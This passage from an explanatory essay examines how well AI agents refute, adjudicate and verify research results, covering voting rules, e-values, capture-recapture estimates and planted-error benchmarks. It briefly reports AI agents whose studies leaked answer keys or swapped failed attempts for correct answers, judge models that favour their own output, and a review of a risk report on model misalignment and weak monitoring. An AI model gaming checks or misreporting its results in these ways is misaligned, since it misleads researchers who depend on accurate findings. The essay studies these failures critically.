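All these figures assume that the refuters' votes are independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested juries of AI judges and found that majority voting did not reliably improve accuracy, because the judges' errors were correlated. The paper models this dependence with one number, ρ, which is 0 when votes are independent and 1 when the judges always vote the same way. The table applies that model to the five refuters, with an illustrative ρ of 0.25.

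| Rule for rejecting a result | Flawed results caught, independent | Sound results lost, independent | Flawed results caught, ρ = 0.25 | Sound results lost, ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any objection | 97% | 41% | 87% | 29% |
| At least two objections | 81% | 8% | 70% | 13% |
| At least three objections | 50% | 0.9% | 50% | 6% |
| Any objection that the adjudicator upholds | 96% | 4.9% | 86% | 4.7% |

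Correlation makes each rule worse at what it did best. The any-objection rule now misses 13% of flawed results instead of 3%, and the three-objection rule loses more than six times as many sound results as before. The adjudicator still protects sound results but cannot uphold an objection that nobody made, so it misses 14% of flaws instead of 4%. If ρ were 1, the five refuters would be no better than one, and every voting rule would catch 50% of flawed results and lose 10% of sound ones.

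Counting also ignores the content of the objections. Three refuters might have unrelated, weak suspicions, while a fourth has a failing test and an objection that no other refuter shares. In Agarwal's OpenSSL campaign, ten agents confirmed a flaw that did not exist, and the one agent that ran the software was right. It seems better to send a result to an adjudicator after any objection, and to use the count only to decide which results to look at first.

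### How well models judge objections

The adjudicator in that example was invented, and it was good at its job. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured how well 14 language models do a very similar job. Each model commented on 366 faulty Python programs by school students, explaining what was wrong and how to fix it. The same models then judged whether each comment was valid. Such a comment is usually an objection to the program, so the judges were in effect adjudicators.

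Human experts labelled nearly 6,000 comments by six of the models. About 7.5% were invalid, because the suggestion was wrong or referred to code that wasn't in the program. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. Invalid comments are so rare that overall agreement with the experts hides this weakness, since a judge that accepted every comment would agree more than 92% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but also 16% of the valid ones.

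Such an adjudicator would be little help to the five refuters. If it upheld 96% of true objections and 75% of false ones, the any-objection rule would still reject 32% of sound results, compared with 41% without an adjudicator.

When Jain and colleagues combined the judges' votes by majority, they rejected only 19.2% of the invalid comments. They then tried a *minority veto*, which rejects a comment if at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid. This rejected 30.9% of the invalid comments and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones.

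The veto is better than a majority vote because the judges' usual mistake is to agree too readily, so a few dissenters deserve extra weight. It still lets through more than two-thirds of the invalid comments, and most of its rejections would be wrong because valid comments are much more common. At those rates, it would reject about 140 invalid comments and 250 valid ones in the labelled set. The researchers chose the threshold of four by comparing the options with the human labels, so anyone who copies the method needs some labelled examples first.

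A third approach used the labels to estimate how lenient each judge was and corrected for it. Jain and colleagues compared the estimated share of valid comments with the true share for each model that wrote comments. The largest error was 2.8 percentage points with the veto and 1.2 with the correction. Agarwal's paper credits this roughly twofold improvement to the veto, but it came from the correction. The correction can't settle a dispute about a particular comment, because it estimates how many comments are bad without identifying which ones.

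All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be stricter. Jain and colleagues also used them without further training, whereas DeepSeek trained its meta-verifier specifically to recognize invented faults.

### Adding up evidence from several tests

A vote reduces each refuter's evidence to yes or no, which discards information about how strong the evidence is. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin et al., 2025) presents POPPER, a system of AI agents that combines several statistical tests into one verdict and limits how often that verdict is wrong.

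POPPER starts with a claim, for example that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use as a signal. The *null hypothesis* is that it does not. POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis, so a successful refutation supports the original claim. The refuters described so far instead attack the claim itself. If POPPER can't refute the null hypothesis, it calls the original claim unvalidated, which is weaker than calling it false.

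A claim such as "ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2" can't be tested directly, so a design agent derives something measurable from it. If ZAP70 had nothing to do with interleukin-2, its activity should not rise and fall with the activity of genes in the interleukin-2 pathway. This becomes the null hypothesis of one test. The design agent sees the column names and descriptions of the available datasets but not the data, so it can't look for a test that the data already favour. It criticizes and revises its own proposal, and a separate checker discards proposals that aren't relevant enough to the main claim. An execution agent then writes and runs the analysis and returns a *p-value*, the probability of seeing data at least this extreme if the test's null hypothesis is true.

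Running tests until one gives a low p-value is a mistake, because an agent that ran up to five independent tests and stopped at the first p-value below 0.1 would validate 41% of false hypotheses. The calculation is the same as for the five refuters who could each reject a result alone.

POPPER avoids this by turning each p-value into an *e-value* with the formula

**e = κ × p^(κ − 1)**

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. When κ is 0.5, the formula becomes 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.25 then gives an e-value of exactly 1, which is neutral. A smaller p-value gives an e-value above 1 and counts against the null hypothesis, while a larger one gives an e-value below 1 and weakens the case.

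An e-value works like the payout on a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the payout averages no more than a dollar. POPPER multiplies the e-values from its tests together, which is like betting the whole payout on each new test. The average is still no more than a dollar, however many tests POPPER runs and even if it uses the results so far to decide when to stop. The chance that the final payout reaches $10 is therefore at most one in ten, because a higher chance would push the average above a dollar.

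POPPER rejects the null hypothesis when the product reaches 1/α, where α is the error rate the user will accept. For an α of 0.1, the threshold is 10. Huang and colleagues give the p-values and running totals for the ZAP70 example, and the e-values below are calculated with a κ of 0.5.

| Round | Question tested | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the ZAP70 protein physically interact with the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
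| 2 | Does ZAP70's activity vary with that of the pathway's genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| 3 | Do DNA variants that change ZAP70's activity also change the pathway's activity? | Test failed | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 4 | Do people with rare variants in ZAP70 have unusual immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

The published total can be reproduced only by counting the failed third round as 0.5. The product passes 10 in the fourth round, so POPPER validates the hypothesis. A single test needs a p-value of 0.0025 or lower to reach that threshold alone, so the second p-value was not enough by itself, though it would have impressed many readers. Two tests with p-values of 0.025 would also just reach the threshold.

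### How POPPER performed

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on 86 hypotheses from DiscoveryBench, a collection drawn from published research in several fields, and on two sets of hypotheses about which genes regulate an immune protein. They created false hypotheses by shuffling the columns of the data to remove any real relationship. *Power* is the share of true hypotheses that a method validates. The table compares POPPER with Fisher's method, an older way of combining p-values that assumes the tests are independent and does not account for stopping early. Both methods used Claude Sonnet 3.5 and an α of 0.1.

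| Benchmark | POPPER, false hypotheses validated | POPPER, power | Fisher, false hypotheses validated | Fisher, power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoveryBench | 10.3% | 63.8% | 31.1% | 74.1% |
| Interleukin-2 | 8.2% | 58.0% | 26.4% | 80.0% |
| Interferon-gamma | 8.5% | 59.1% | 17.3% | 65.0% |

POPPER kept its error rate near or below the promised 10%, and the slight excess on DiscoveryBench is within the variation between runs. In exchange, it left about two in five true hypotheses unvalidated.

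Nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians, who all had doctorates or were working towards them, also did the interleukin-2 task. Their error rate and power were close to POPPER's. The differences were not statistically significant, but with only nine people, a real difference could easily go undetected. POPPER finished 9.7 times faster and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests.

The mathematical guarantee holds only if the agents follow the rules. The easiest rule to break is that each test must be relevant, meaning that if the main null hypothesis is true, every small null hypothesis must also be true. When Huang and colleagues removed the relevance checker, POPPER validated 34% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses. When they kept the checker but used a weaker model, Claude Haiku 3.5, it validated 78%. The checker is also somewhat lenient. It rated 85% of proposed tests as strongly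 implied by the hypothesis, compared with 77% when three of the researchers rated 90 proposals by hand.

An irrelevant test can produce a false positive. In the paper's example, as Fa and Culjak recount it, the agent found a statistically significant link between DNA variants and the activity of a gene in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, and took it as evidence of regulation where none existed. Such a link shows that the variants are associated with how active the gene is, but not that the gene controls something else. The p-value could be correct and still have no bearing on the claim, and multiplying in more tests of the same kind would only increase confidence in the verdict.

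Shuffling the data destroys misleading associations like this one along with the real ones, so the measured error rates probably understate how often POPPER would go wrong on real data.

Refuters could use the same arithmetic. Their null hypothesis would be that the result is sound, and they would reject the result when the product of their e-values reached 10. They would then wrongly reject at most 10% of sound results, however many tests they ran, provided each test was one that a sound result should pass. A clumsily reworded mathematics test would not meet that condition, because a sound result could fail it.

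### Estimating the errors nobody has found

A result can survive because nobody found its errors, so it is useful to estimate how many remain. Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking and releasing some, then checking what share of a later catch has marks. This method, called *capture-recapture*, also works for errors.

Suppose two refuters examine a long report separately. One finds 12 real errors and the other finds 10, and six errors are on both lists. The second refuter found six of the first one's 12, which suggests a recall of 50%. If the second refuter's 10 errors are half of the total, there are about 20 in all:

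**12 × 10 / 6 = 20**

Together the refuters have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so about four remain unseen.

The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. One more shared error would lower it to about 17, and one fewer would raise it to 24. The adjudicator also has to remove false objections before the calculation. If three of the unshared objections on each list were mistaken, the real counts would be nine and seven, and the estimate would fall from 20 to 10.5.

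Correlated misses make the estimate too low. Suppose the report contains 30 errors. Two independent refuters who found 12 and 10 of them would have only four in common on average. But if some errors are obvious and others subtle, both refuters will tend to find the obvious ones, and might share six. The formula would then estimate 20 errors in total, with four unseen, when 14 were actually unseen. At worst, there may be a whole class of errors that neither refuter can recognize, and these don't affect the estimate because they never appear on either list.

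Refuters who search different parts of a report produce the opposite mistake. They find few of the same errors, so the formula overestimates how many remain. The calculation only makes sense if the refuters had the same material and the same chance of finding each error. Even then, it is safer to treat the result as a minimum if they run on similar models.

### Claims that no single test can settle

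Some claims rest on a long argument that no single experiment can confirm or refute. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* contains such an argument about *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Its eight main claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that severe, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely to run through all of a model's behaviour. Four narrower claims support the second of these, including one based on experience with earlier models. An objection to any of them would weaken the argument but might not overturn its conclusion.

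METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, examined the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

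The reviewers' objections overturn the claim that Anthropic had shown the risk to be low, but not the claim that the risk was low. A single verdict of "upheld" or "refuted" would have hidden this difference, so an adjudicator needs to know which claim a refuter was attacking and should rule on each separately. The distinction also affects how long the conclusion can last. If the risk was low because the models could not do much damage, showing that a more capable model is also low-risk would require a new argument.

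The agreement is not very strong evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The internal version helped because it included examples missing from the public version, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review, though it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

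METR has separated the conclusion from the argument in other reviews too. In February, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the argument did not adequately support this claim. After a later assessment with much more access to private data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk had been low in July. But METR thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then, so the objection mattered even though the main conclusion was upheld.

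### Biased adjudicators

An adjudicator can also favour one side. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and they preferred their own output to better work by humans. A model with that preference would be a poor judge of a human's objection to its own result.

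An adjudicator may be biased towards another model from the same developer. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) notes that in earlier studies models favoured their own judgements and those of related models, even after the researchers accounted for quality. A model might recognize its own work, or it might prefer familiar text or a style it also uses. If style is the cause, hiding the authors' names won't remove the bias. The bias could favour either side. For example, an adjudicator related to the refuter might be too quick to uphold its objections.

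Judges can also be swayed by things unrelated to authorship, such as the order in which they see the answers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* had eight models choose the better of two answers and then swapped the order. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, changed its verdict 32% of the time. The much stronger MiniMax-M2.7 still did so 14.7% of the time. Harmless filler text also influenced the judges, though it affected the stronger ones far less. An operator can detect the order effect by presenting each dispute twice, once with the objection first and once with the author's reply first. If the verdict changes, the dispute should go to a person or wait for a test.

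## How many errors refuting agents find, and whether they miss the same ones

Nobody can calculate a checker's recall on an ordinary paper, because nobody knows how many errors the paper contains. Capture-recapture gives a rough estimate at best. Researchers who want a more reliable figure plant the errors themselves. They change or delete something in a paper, record exactly what they did, and give the altered paper to a checker that hasn't seen the original. A person or a model then compares the checker's objections with that record.

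The share of planted errors that agents find depends heavily on which errors are chosen. Litvak (2026) had to make harder errors for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* because AI models found the first set so easily that the test was useless. Objections that match no planted error are hard to interpret, since the original paper probably had faults of its own. Planted errors therefore measure recall much better than precision.

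In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues published a trial that gave human referees a test of this kind. Reviewers at a general medical journal read a manuscript with eight inserted weaknesses. The 221 reviewers found two on average, a recall of 25%, and 16% found none, according to the summary in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026).

That is a low bar for a refuter, because the referees were doing ordinary reviewing and had no special reason to hunt for errors. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, set a higher bar by comparing AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors had judged unusually good. The AI reviews did better on every measure they tried. Other comparisons they cite had mixed results. Human reviewers of 119 articles in BMJ Open raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did, while two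 editors at a cardiology journal, who didn't know which reviews were AI-written, preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria. A review can be better in many ways without catching more errors, so these results don't replace a count of how many known errors each reviewer finds.

### The CRED benchmark

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott built their benchmark around a codebook called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), which lists critical kinds of error that a paper evaluating a policy could contain. They give the example of a paper that reports downloading census data, using a particular regression method, and estimating an effect of 15 percentage points with a p-value of 0.02. Each statement is either true of the work or not, so a verifier should be able to check them all.

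By September 2026 the benchmark covered 80 verifier configurations. On papers with a single planted error, the first models trained to reason at length before answering caught around 30% of the errors in early 2025. The best models caught five in six by February 2026, and Codex 5.6 Sol caught 99% in July. The lowest price at which a verifier could catch half of the errors fell roughly 90-fold in a year.

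Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that recall was lower when a paper contained more than one error. They tested 18 configurations, which did not include all the newest models. A verifier may stop looking once it has found one error, or one error may hide another. Verifiers' confidence scores are poorly calibrated, so they would give a reader little warning of missed errors.

Codex 5.6 Sol's 99% recall needs a precision figure beside it, because a verifier that reported every imaginable fault would also have high recall. An expert judged whether findings were valid, but only for Codex 5.5, which had the best recall when the researchers chose it. The test therefore doesn't show how many false alarms Codex 5.6 Sol raises.

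These limits affect how to read the scan of 1,000 AI-written papers, in which the verifier reported severe errors in 842. Some of those errors invalidated a paper's headline result, according to the Economist article that Cowen quotes. The verifier reported at least one error in every paper, so many papers probably had several, and its recall was presumably below its best. Missed errors would not change the count much, because a paper with three severe errors still counts if the verifier finds one of them. But a single false alarm can add a paper with no severe errors to the count.

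Few of the objections raised in the companion check of 100 top-journal papers were serious. The firm Refine ran the check with several AI models and had a person look for serious errors. Refine flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error.

### Four flawed theory papers

Toda (2026), in *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, tested models on real errors instead of planted ones. The test used four published papers with mistakes that Toda had helped to find or correct. Toda pointed the models to the key result in each paper and asked whether it was right.

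The most informative case is a 1985 paper by Jean Tirole, who later won a Nobel prize. In one proposition, Tirole claims that under certain conditions an economy must contain an asset bubble, meaning an asset priced above the value of the income it will pay. At one step of the proof, he concludes that the interest rate must settle at a particular long-run value because a quantity in the model shrinks to zero. But the interest rate could instead rise without limit while the economy's capital shrinks to zero. The assumption meant to keep the economy stable works only near its steady state. More than 2,000 works cited the paper, and the correction appeared in May 2026.

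Toda asked Gemini, Refine, Claude and ChatGPT about the paper, and none of them found this flaw unaided. Gemini called the proof logically sound and kept defending it with new but mistaken arguments until Toda uploaded the published refutation. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro raised some smaller problems but judged the core of the proof correct. When Toda asked why the interest rate had to settle, ChatGPT identified the gap, and after several more prompts it built a valid counterexample with a complete proof. It probably constructed the counterexample instead of retrieving it, because the counterexample differed from the published one and Toda had switched off the model's memory and web search.

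The table shows how the three models that Toda tried on all four papers answered the opening question.

| Flawed paper | Year of correction or critique | Gemini | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stachurski and Toda, 2019 | 2020 | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Kocherlakota, 1992 | 2023 | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Miao and Wang, 2018 | 2025 | Missed | Found | Found |
| Tirole, 1985 | 2026 | Missed | Missed | Missed |

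Toda concludes that no model located a true error without substantial human guidance. This is true of Tirole's paper but seems too strong for the others. The proof in Kocherlakota's paper assumed a sequence that never settles down must keep making jumps of some minimum size. ChatGPT Pro immediately identified this assumption as false. The sine of log(t + 1) is a counterexample, since it keeps swinging between −1 and 1 as t grows, but in ever smaller steps. ChatGPT Pro then proved the original statement with an argument that Toda thought more elegant than the published correction. It also identified the main gaps in the proof by Stachurski and Toda. The Miao and Wang result is weaker evidence against Toda's conclusion, because the opening question already explained how their definition of a bubble might conflict with the standard one.

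ChatGPT Pro missed only Tirole's mistake, which was the most recently corrected of the four. It may have seen the other three corrections in training, or Tirole's mistake may be harder to spot. Four papers are too few to tell which explanation is right. Stronger models have come out since Toda ran the tests in the spring.

### Contradictions, omissions and false premises

A recall of 99% in one study is compatible with a unanimous miss in the other. Codex 5.6 Sol was newer than Toda's models, and checking an empirical policy study differs from checking a mathematical proof. The errors also differ in how much evidence of them a reader can find in the paper.

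Someone who alters a finished paper often leaves other passages that still agree with the original. If the methods section now gives a sample of 412 people and a table still adds up to 214, a checker can catch the error by comparing the two. A checker with a codebook can also look up which comparisons to make.

In Litvak's test, every system missed the same seven of the 100 planted errors, and all seven were deletions. A deletion leaves no contradiction in the text, so the checker has to know what the paper should have said. In one paper, Litvak deleted the details of preregistration (a research plan that authors publish in advance) and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without those passages, a careful referee would ask whether the authors had tried several analyses and kept the one that worked, but no system raised this concern.

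A false premise can be even harder to find, because everything else in the paper rests on it. The rest of Tirole's argument was consistent with the flawed step. A checker had to imagine an economy that Tirole hadn't considered in order to object, and no list of error types describes that economy in advance. The inflated mathematics score is a similar case, since a report of 90% would agree with its own code, tables and conclusions.

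*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* also describes a split between technical and conceptual errors, in a test where agents reviewed 72 student research projects. The agents reliably caught technical, code and data problems but missed problems of interpretation and context. A recall figure is therefore hard to use without knowing which kinds of error the benchmark contains, and nobody knows how common each kind is in real papers.

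### When agents can run the code

Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues studied checking on a much larger scale in *A Society of AI Scientists*. For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote studies, posted them with their code and data, and reviewed each other's work. Most of the studies involved training or examining language models, so other agents could check the results by running code. Maier (2026) reports the results in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*.

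Regeneration found nothing wrong. Agents recomputed headline findings from the saved output files and reproduced every claim they tested.

In the last week, one laboratory's agents founded a journal, and its referees stopped working for a while because their account had run out of credit. The agent acting as editor read the code of three waiting submissions itself and found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes. One submission's verifier looked up the answer key, another's prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and a script in the third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Recomputing numbers from the output files would not have exposed these faults, because they had already affected the outputs.

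Less than two minutes after the editor's warning, another agent rechecked a study it had submitted, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, the reported accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and was no longer statistically significant. The score on the invented mathematics test fell from 90% to 70% for the same reason. The editor succeeded after switching from text to code, so access to the code may have mattered more than any determination to find fault.

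The journal's referees normally read only the text. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, a recall of 69%, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which openly disclosed the limitation. As the editor put it, they "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one." Despite the recall, their verdicts therefore give almost no information about which drafts to trust. If a journal received all 32 drafts and rejected every one that drew the objection, five of the 11 remaining drafts would be broken, or 45%, compared with 50% before review.

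A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the deposited data.

| Referee's label | Criticisms run | Overturned the headline conclusion | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 156 | 77 | 49% |
| Minor | 120 | 24 | 20% |

Criticisms labeled major were about two and a half times as likely to overturn the conclusion as those labeled minor, but about half of the major ones did not overturn it. Nearly a quarter of the criticisms that did overturn a result were labeled minor. Running the scripts picked out 101 successful refutations from a mediocre set of objections.

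Execution did not help with every kind of error. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% presented the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was no effect. The numbers in such an abstract can all be correct even though the agent drew the wrong conclusion from them.

### Pooling different checkers

If refuters overlook different errors, an operator can raise recall by combining their findings. Litvak's test gives some of the clearest evidence that this works. It used ten psychology papers, each with ten planted errors that Litvak drew from a list of 62 types. Nine model versions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and two commercial tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3, reviewed the papers. The table shows a selection.

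| Checker | Planted errors found, out of 100 | Comments on the ten papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning effort | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 |
| All nine model versions together | 91 | 3,211 |
| All eleven systems together | 93 | 3,641 |

Litvak also gave the papers to the same models three more times, and the repeats found no additional errors, though Litvak notes that reruns with more randomness in the models' answers might have done better. Adding different checkers to the best one raised the number of errors found from 71 to 93.

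The pooled total only partly supports Litvak's description of the models' errors as surprisingly uncorrelated. If the eleven systems had missed errors independently, the chance that all of them missed a given error would be the product of their miss rates, or about 0.00015. A set of 100 errors would then have about a 1.5% chance of containing even one that every system missed, but all eleven missed seven. Knight and Leveson's programmers showed the same pattern, in which some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, and here the hard part was noticing what was missing.

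Reaching the pooled figure would also require a perfect adjudicator to find the 93 errors among 3,641 comments, many of them presumably duplicates. Litvak did not measure how many of the other comments were correct.

Pooling did worse when researchers compared AI reviewers with human ones. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) reports on a study by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues of 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. The pooled reviews of eight models from different families failed to mention 33 to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. The panel of eight agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings.

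Some of the missed weaknesses may have been matters of taste, or wrong. The analysis also did not count problems that only the models noticed. Still, it suggests that tests with planted errors, which have definite answers, overstate how much of a human referee's work a panel of models can cover.

### Shared wrong answers

Models from different companies learn from much the same text, which may explain part of the overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

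| Dataset | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when from different developers. A lab that replaces two weak refuters with two strong ones should therefore expect fewer misses, but more overlap among the remaining ones.

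Some of this agreement may not come from shared errors. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will all choose the right answer and be marked wrong. Kim and colleagues' measure also concerns which mistake two models make, not how often they are wrong on the same question. Even so, a shared wrong answer often seems to reflect a shared belief, which an instruction to refute won't correct. Suppose a paper applies a statistical test under conditions where it isn't valid, and the model has learned that those conditions are fine. Telling the model to refute the paper may make it examine the test more carefully, but it will apply the same mistaken rule and accept the test, because the instruction changes what the model looks for and how readily it objects without adding knowledge it lacks.

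*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors weaken majority voting. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, so the vote rejected many correct answers that only a minority of models gave.

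### What the instruction adds

To learn whether the assignment to refute has any effect of its own, researchers have to change only the assignment and keep the model, context and tools the same. One reason to expect an effect is that programmers are more likely to find a mistake in their code when it produces a surprising result. An order to refute might similarly lead a model to scrutinize results that look normal.

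The wording of a prompt changes AI reviewers' verdicts. Torres (2026), in *No. 034* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, describes an experiment in which changing a single prompt made AI reviewers accept more than four times as many of the same published papers. But a reviewer can become harsher without getting better at telling good papers from bad.

In an invented example, a neutral reviewer catches 50 of 100 flawed results and rejects 10 of 100 sound ones. When told to refute the results, it catches 70 flawed ones and rejects 30 sound ones, so its recall rises by 20 points. Suppose that the neutral reviewer gives every result a suspicion score and rejects those above a threshold, and that the scores for sound and flawed results form two bell curves of equal width. If the neutral reviewer lowered its threshold until it rejected 30 sound results, it would catch about 78 flawed ones. The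 instruction to refute has therefore made the reviewer worse at distinguishing flawed results from sound ones, even though it finds more errors. A comparison of instructions that reports only recall can't show this.

*TwinLab-Bench* (2026) comes fairly close to a controlled comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 worked on four tasks in a simulated laboratory under three sets of instructions, one of which told it to look for flaws. The real flaws it found were minor, such as two instruments with inconsistent voltage models, and none affected the evidence or a key decision. On two of the tasks, the instruction also led it to record as a flaw the evidence that the designers had included to settle the question. However, the experiment had only four tasks, and the flaws were in the simulation, not in a research result.

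Toda's conversations don't isolate the effect of the instruction either, because the opening questions were neutral and each later challenge combined pressure to doubt the proof with a hint about where to look. ChatGPT Pro found the problem in Tirole's proof after one pointed question, while Gemini resisted several and never worked it out. Pressure to doubt a proof seems to help only a model that can already do the mathematics.

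OpenAI trained its code critic, CriticGPT, with a reward for good criticism, and it caught more planted bugs afterward. But the training also gave it a lot of practice on such bugs, which may explain the improvement.

Differences between models could easily hide an effect of the brief or be mistaken for one. Torres also describes a benchmark with 357 errors planted in astrophysics and machine-learning papers, where the choice of model mattered most. Detection rates for three leading models differed by as much as 50 percentage points on the same papers and prompts. A team that introduced a refuter and upgraded its model at the same time might credit the wrong change.

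None of these studies isolates the effect of giving agents an incentive to refute. The better-supported ways of finding more errors are to use a stronger model, add models that differ from it, and let them read and run the code.

### An experiment that would isolate it

A suitable experiment would use one model and change only its task. The model would reproduce the result and report whether the outcomes match in the first condition, review the paper in the ordinary way in the second, and try to show that the result is wrong in the third. Every condition would have the same files, tools and computing budget. The budget matters because an agent that runs three times as long would probably find more errors under any instruction.

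*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) corrupts some of the claims in agents' research reports and asks a fixed auditor to identify them, with or without access to the record of the research. Every run starts in a fresh environment, and the auditor has no network access and no memory of earlier runs. Because the researchers know which claims they corrupted, they can score the answers mechanically. Other researchers could adapt this design to study the incentive by keeping access to the record constant and varying the instruction.

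The papers should include sound results as well as flawed ones, so that the researchers can see false alarms. The flaws should include deletions and false premises as well as altered numbers. Ideally, some would be real errors that were discovered only after the model's training ended, like Tirole's. The researchers could ask for a confidence score with each objection and compare the instructions at thresholds that reject equal numbers of sound results.

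Each condition also needs several runs, because the overlap in the errors they find matters as much as their recall. In the invented results below, every run finds 50 of 100 planted errors.

| Pair of runs | Errors both find | Errors at least one finds |
|---|---|---|
| Two regenerations | 45 | 55 |
| Two refuters | 45 | 55 |
| One regeneration and one refuter | 30 | 70 |

The refuter has no better recall than regeneration here, and the errors found by two refuters overlap as much as those found by two regenerations. A refuter would still be a much better second check after regeneration than another regeneration, because it finds different errors. If the runs were fully independent, two of them would find 75 errors in total, including 25 that both found.

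The experiment would have to be larger than most of those so far. Suppose refuting really raises recall from 60% to 70%, and each instruction gets its own set of errors. The researchers would then need about 350 errors in each set to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Testing every instruction on the same errors would usually reduce that number, but having several errors in the same paper would raise it, because those errors are not fully independent.

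The effect of a reward needs a separate test, because rewarding a model during training is different from instructing a finished model. Researchers could train two copies of one model on the same flawed and sound papers for the same length of time. They would reward one copy for accurately reproducing each paper's numbers. They would reward the other for objections that an adjudicator upholds and penalize it for objections that the adjudicator rejects. Both copies would then do the same regeneration and refutation tasks on new papers. If the copy trained to object found more errors on both tasks, at the same rate of false alarms, its reward would have had an effect that changing the instructions could not produce.

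## When the refutation is wrong

The guest editor in the society of 936 AI scientists tested 156 criticisms that referees had labelled major, and half of them did not overturn the main conclusion. Objections fail for different reasons, and a remedy for one kind of failure may not help with another.

| What went wrong | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The objection is mistaken | A refuter complains that a paper never defines a term, but the definition is on page 3 | Rereading the source |
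| The objection is true but harmless | A theorem fails only for the number zero | Working out what changes once the author fixes it |
| The refuter's test is faulty | The answer key is wrong, so a right answer fails | Running the test on a case with a known answer |
| The refuter picked the analysis | An effect disappears in one of ten reasonable analyses, and the refuter reports only that one | Seeing every analysis the refuter ran |

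### Mistaken and harmless objections

*To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a checker built on GPT-5 that looks for objective mistakes in machine-learning papers and ignores matters of judgement such as novelty. Human experts examined 316 of its objections and confirmed 83.2%, so about 53 were wrong.

The checker then went through 2,500 papers. It flagged an average of 4.7 errors per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers, according to 程浅 (2026), *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. At the same precision, about 0.8 of those 4.7 flags would be false alarms, leaving 3.9 real errors per paper. If real errors are scattered among papers at random, about 98% of papers would still contain at least one, so false alarms hardly affect the headline figure. They matter much more to anyone judging a single paper, because a single flag has about a one-in-six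 chance of being wrong.

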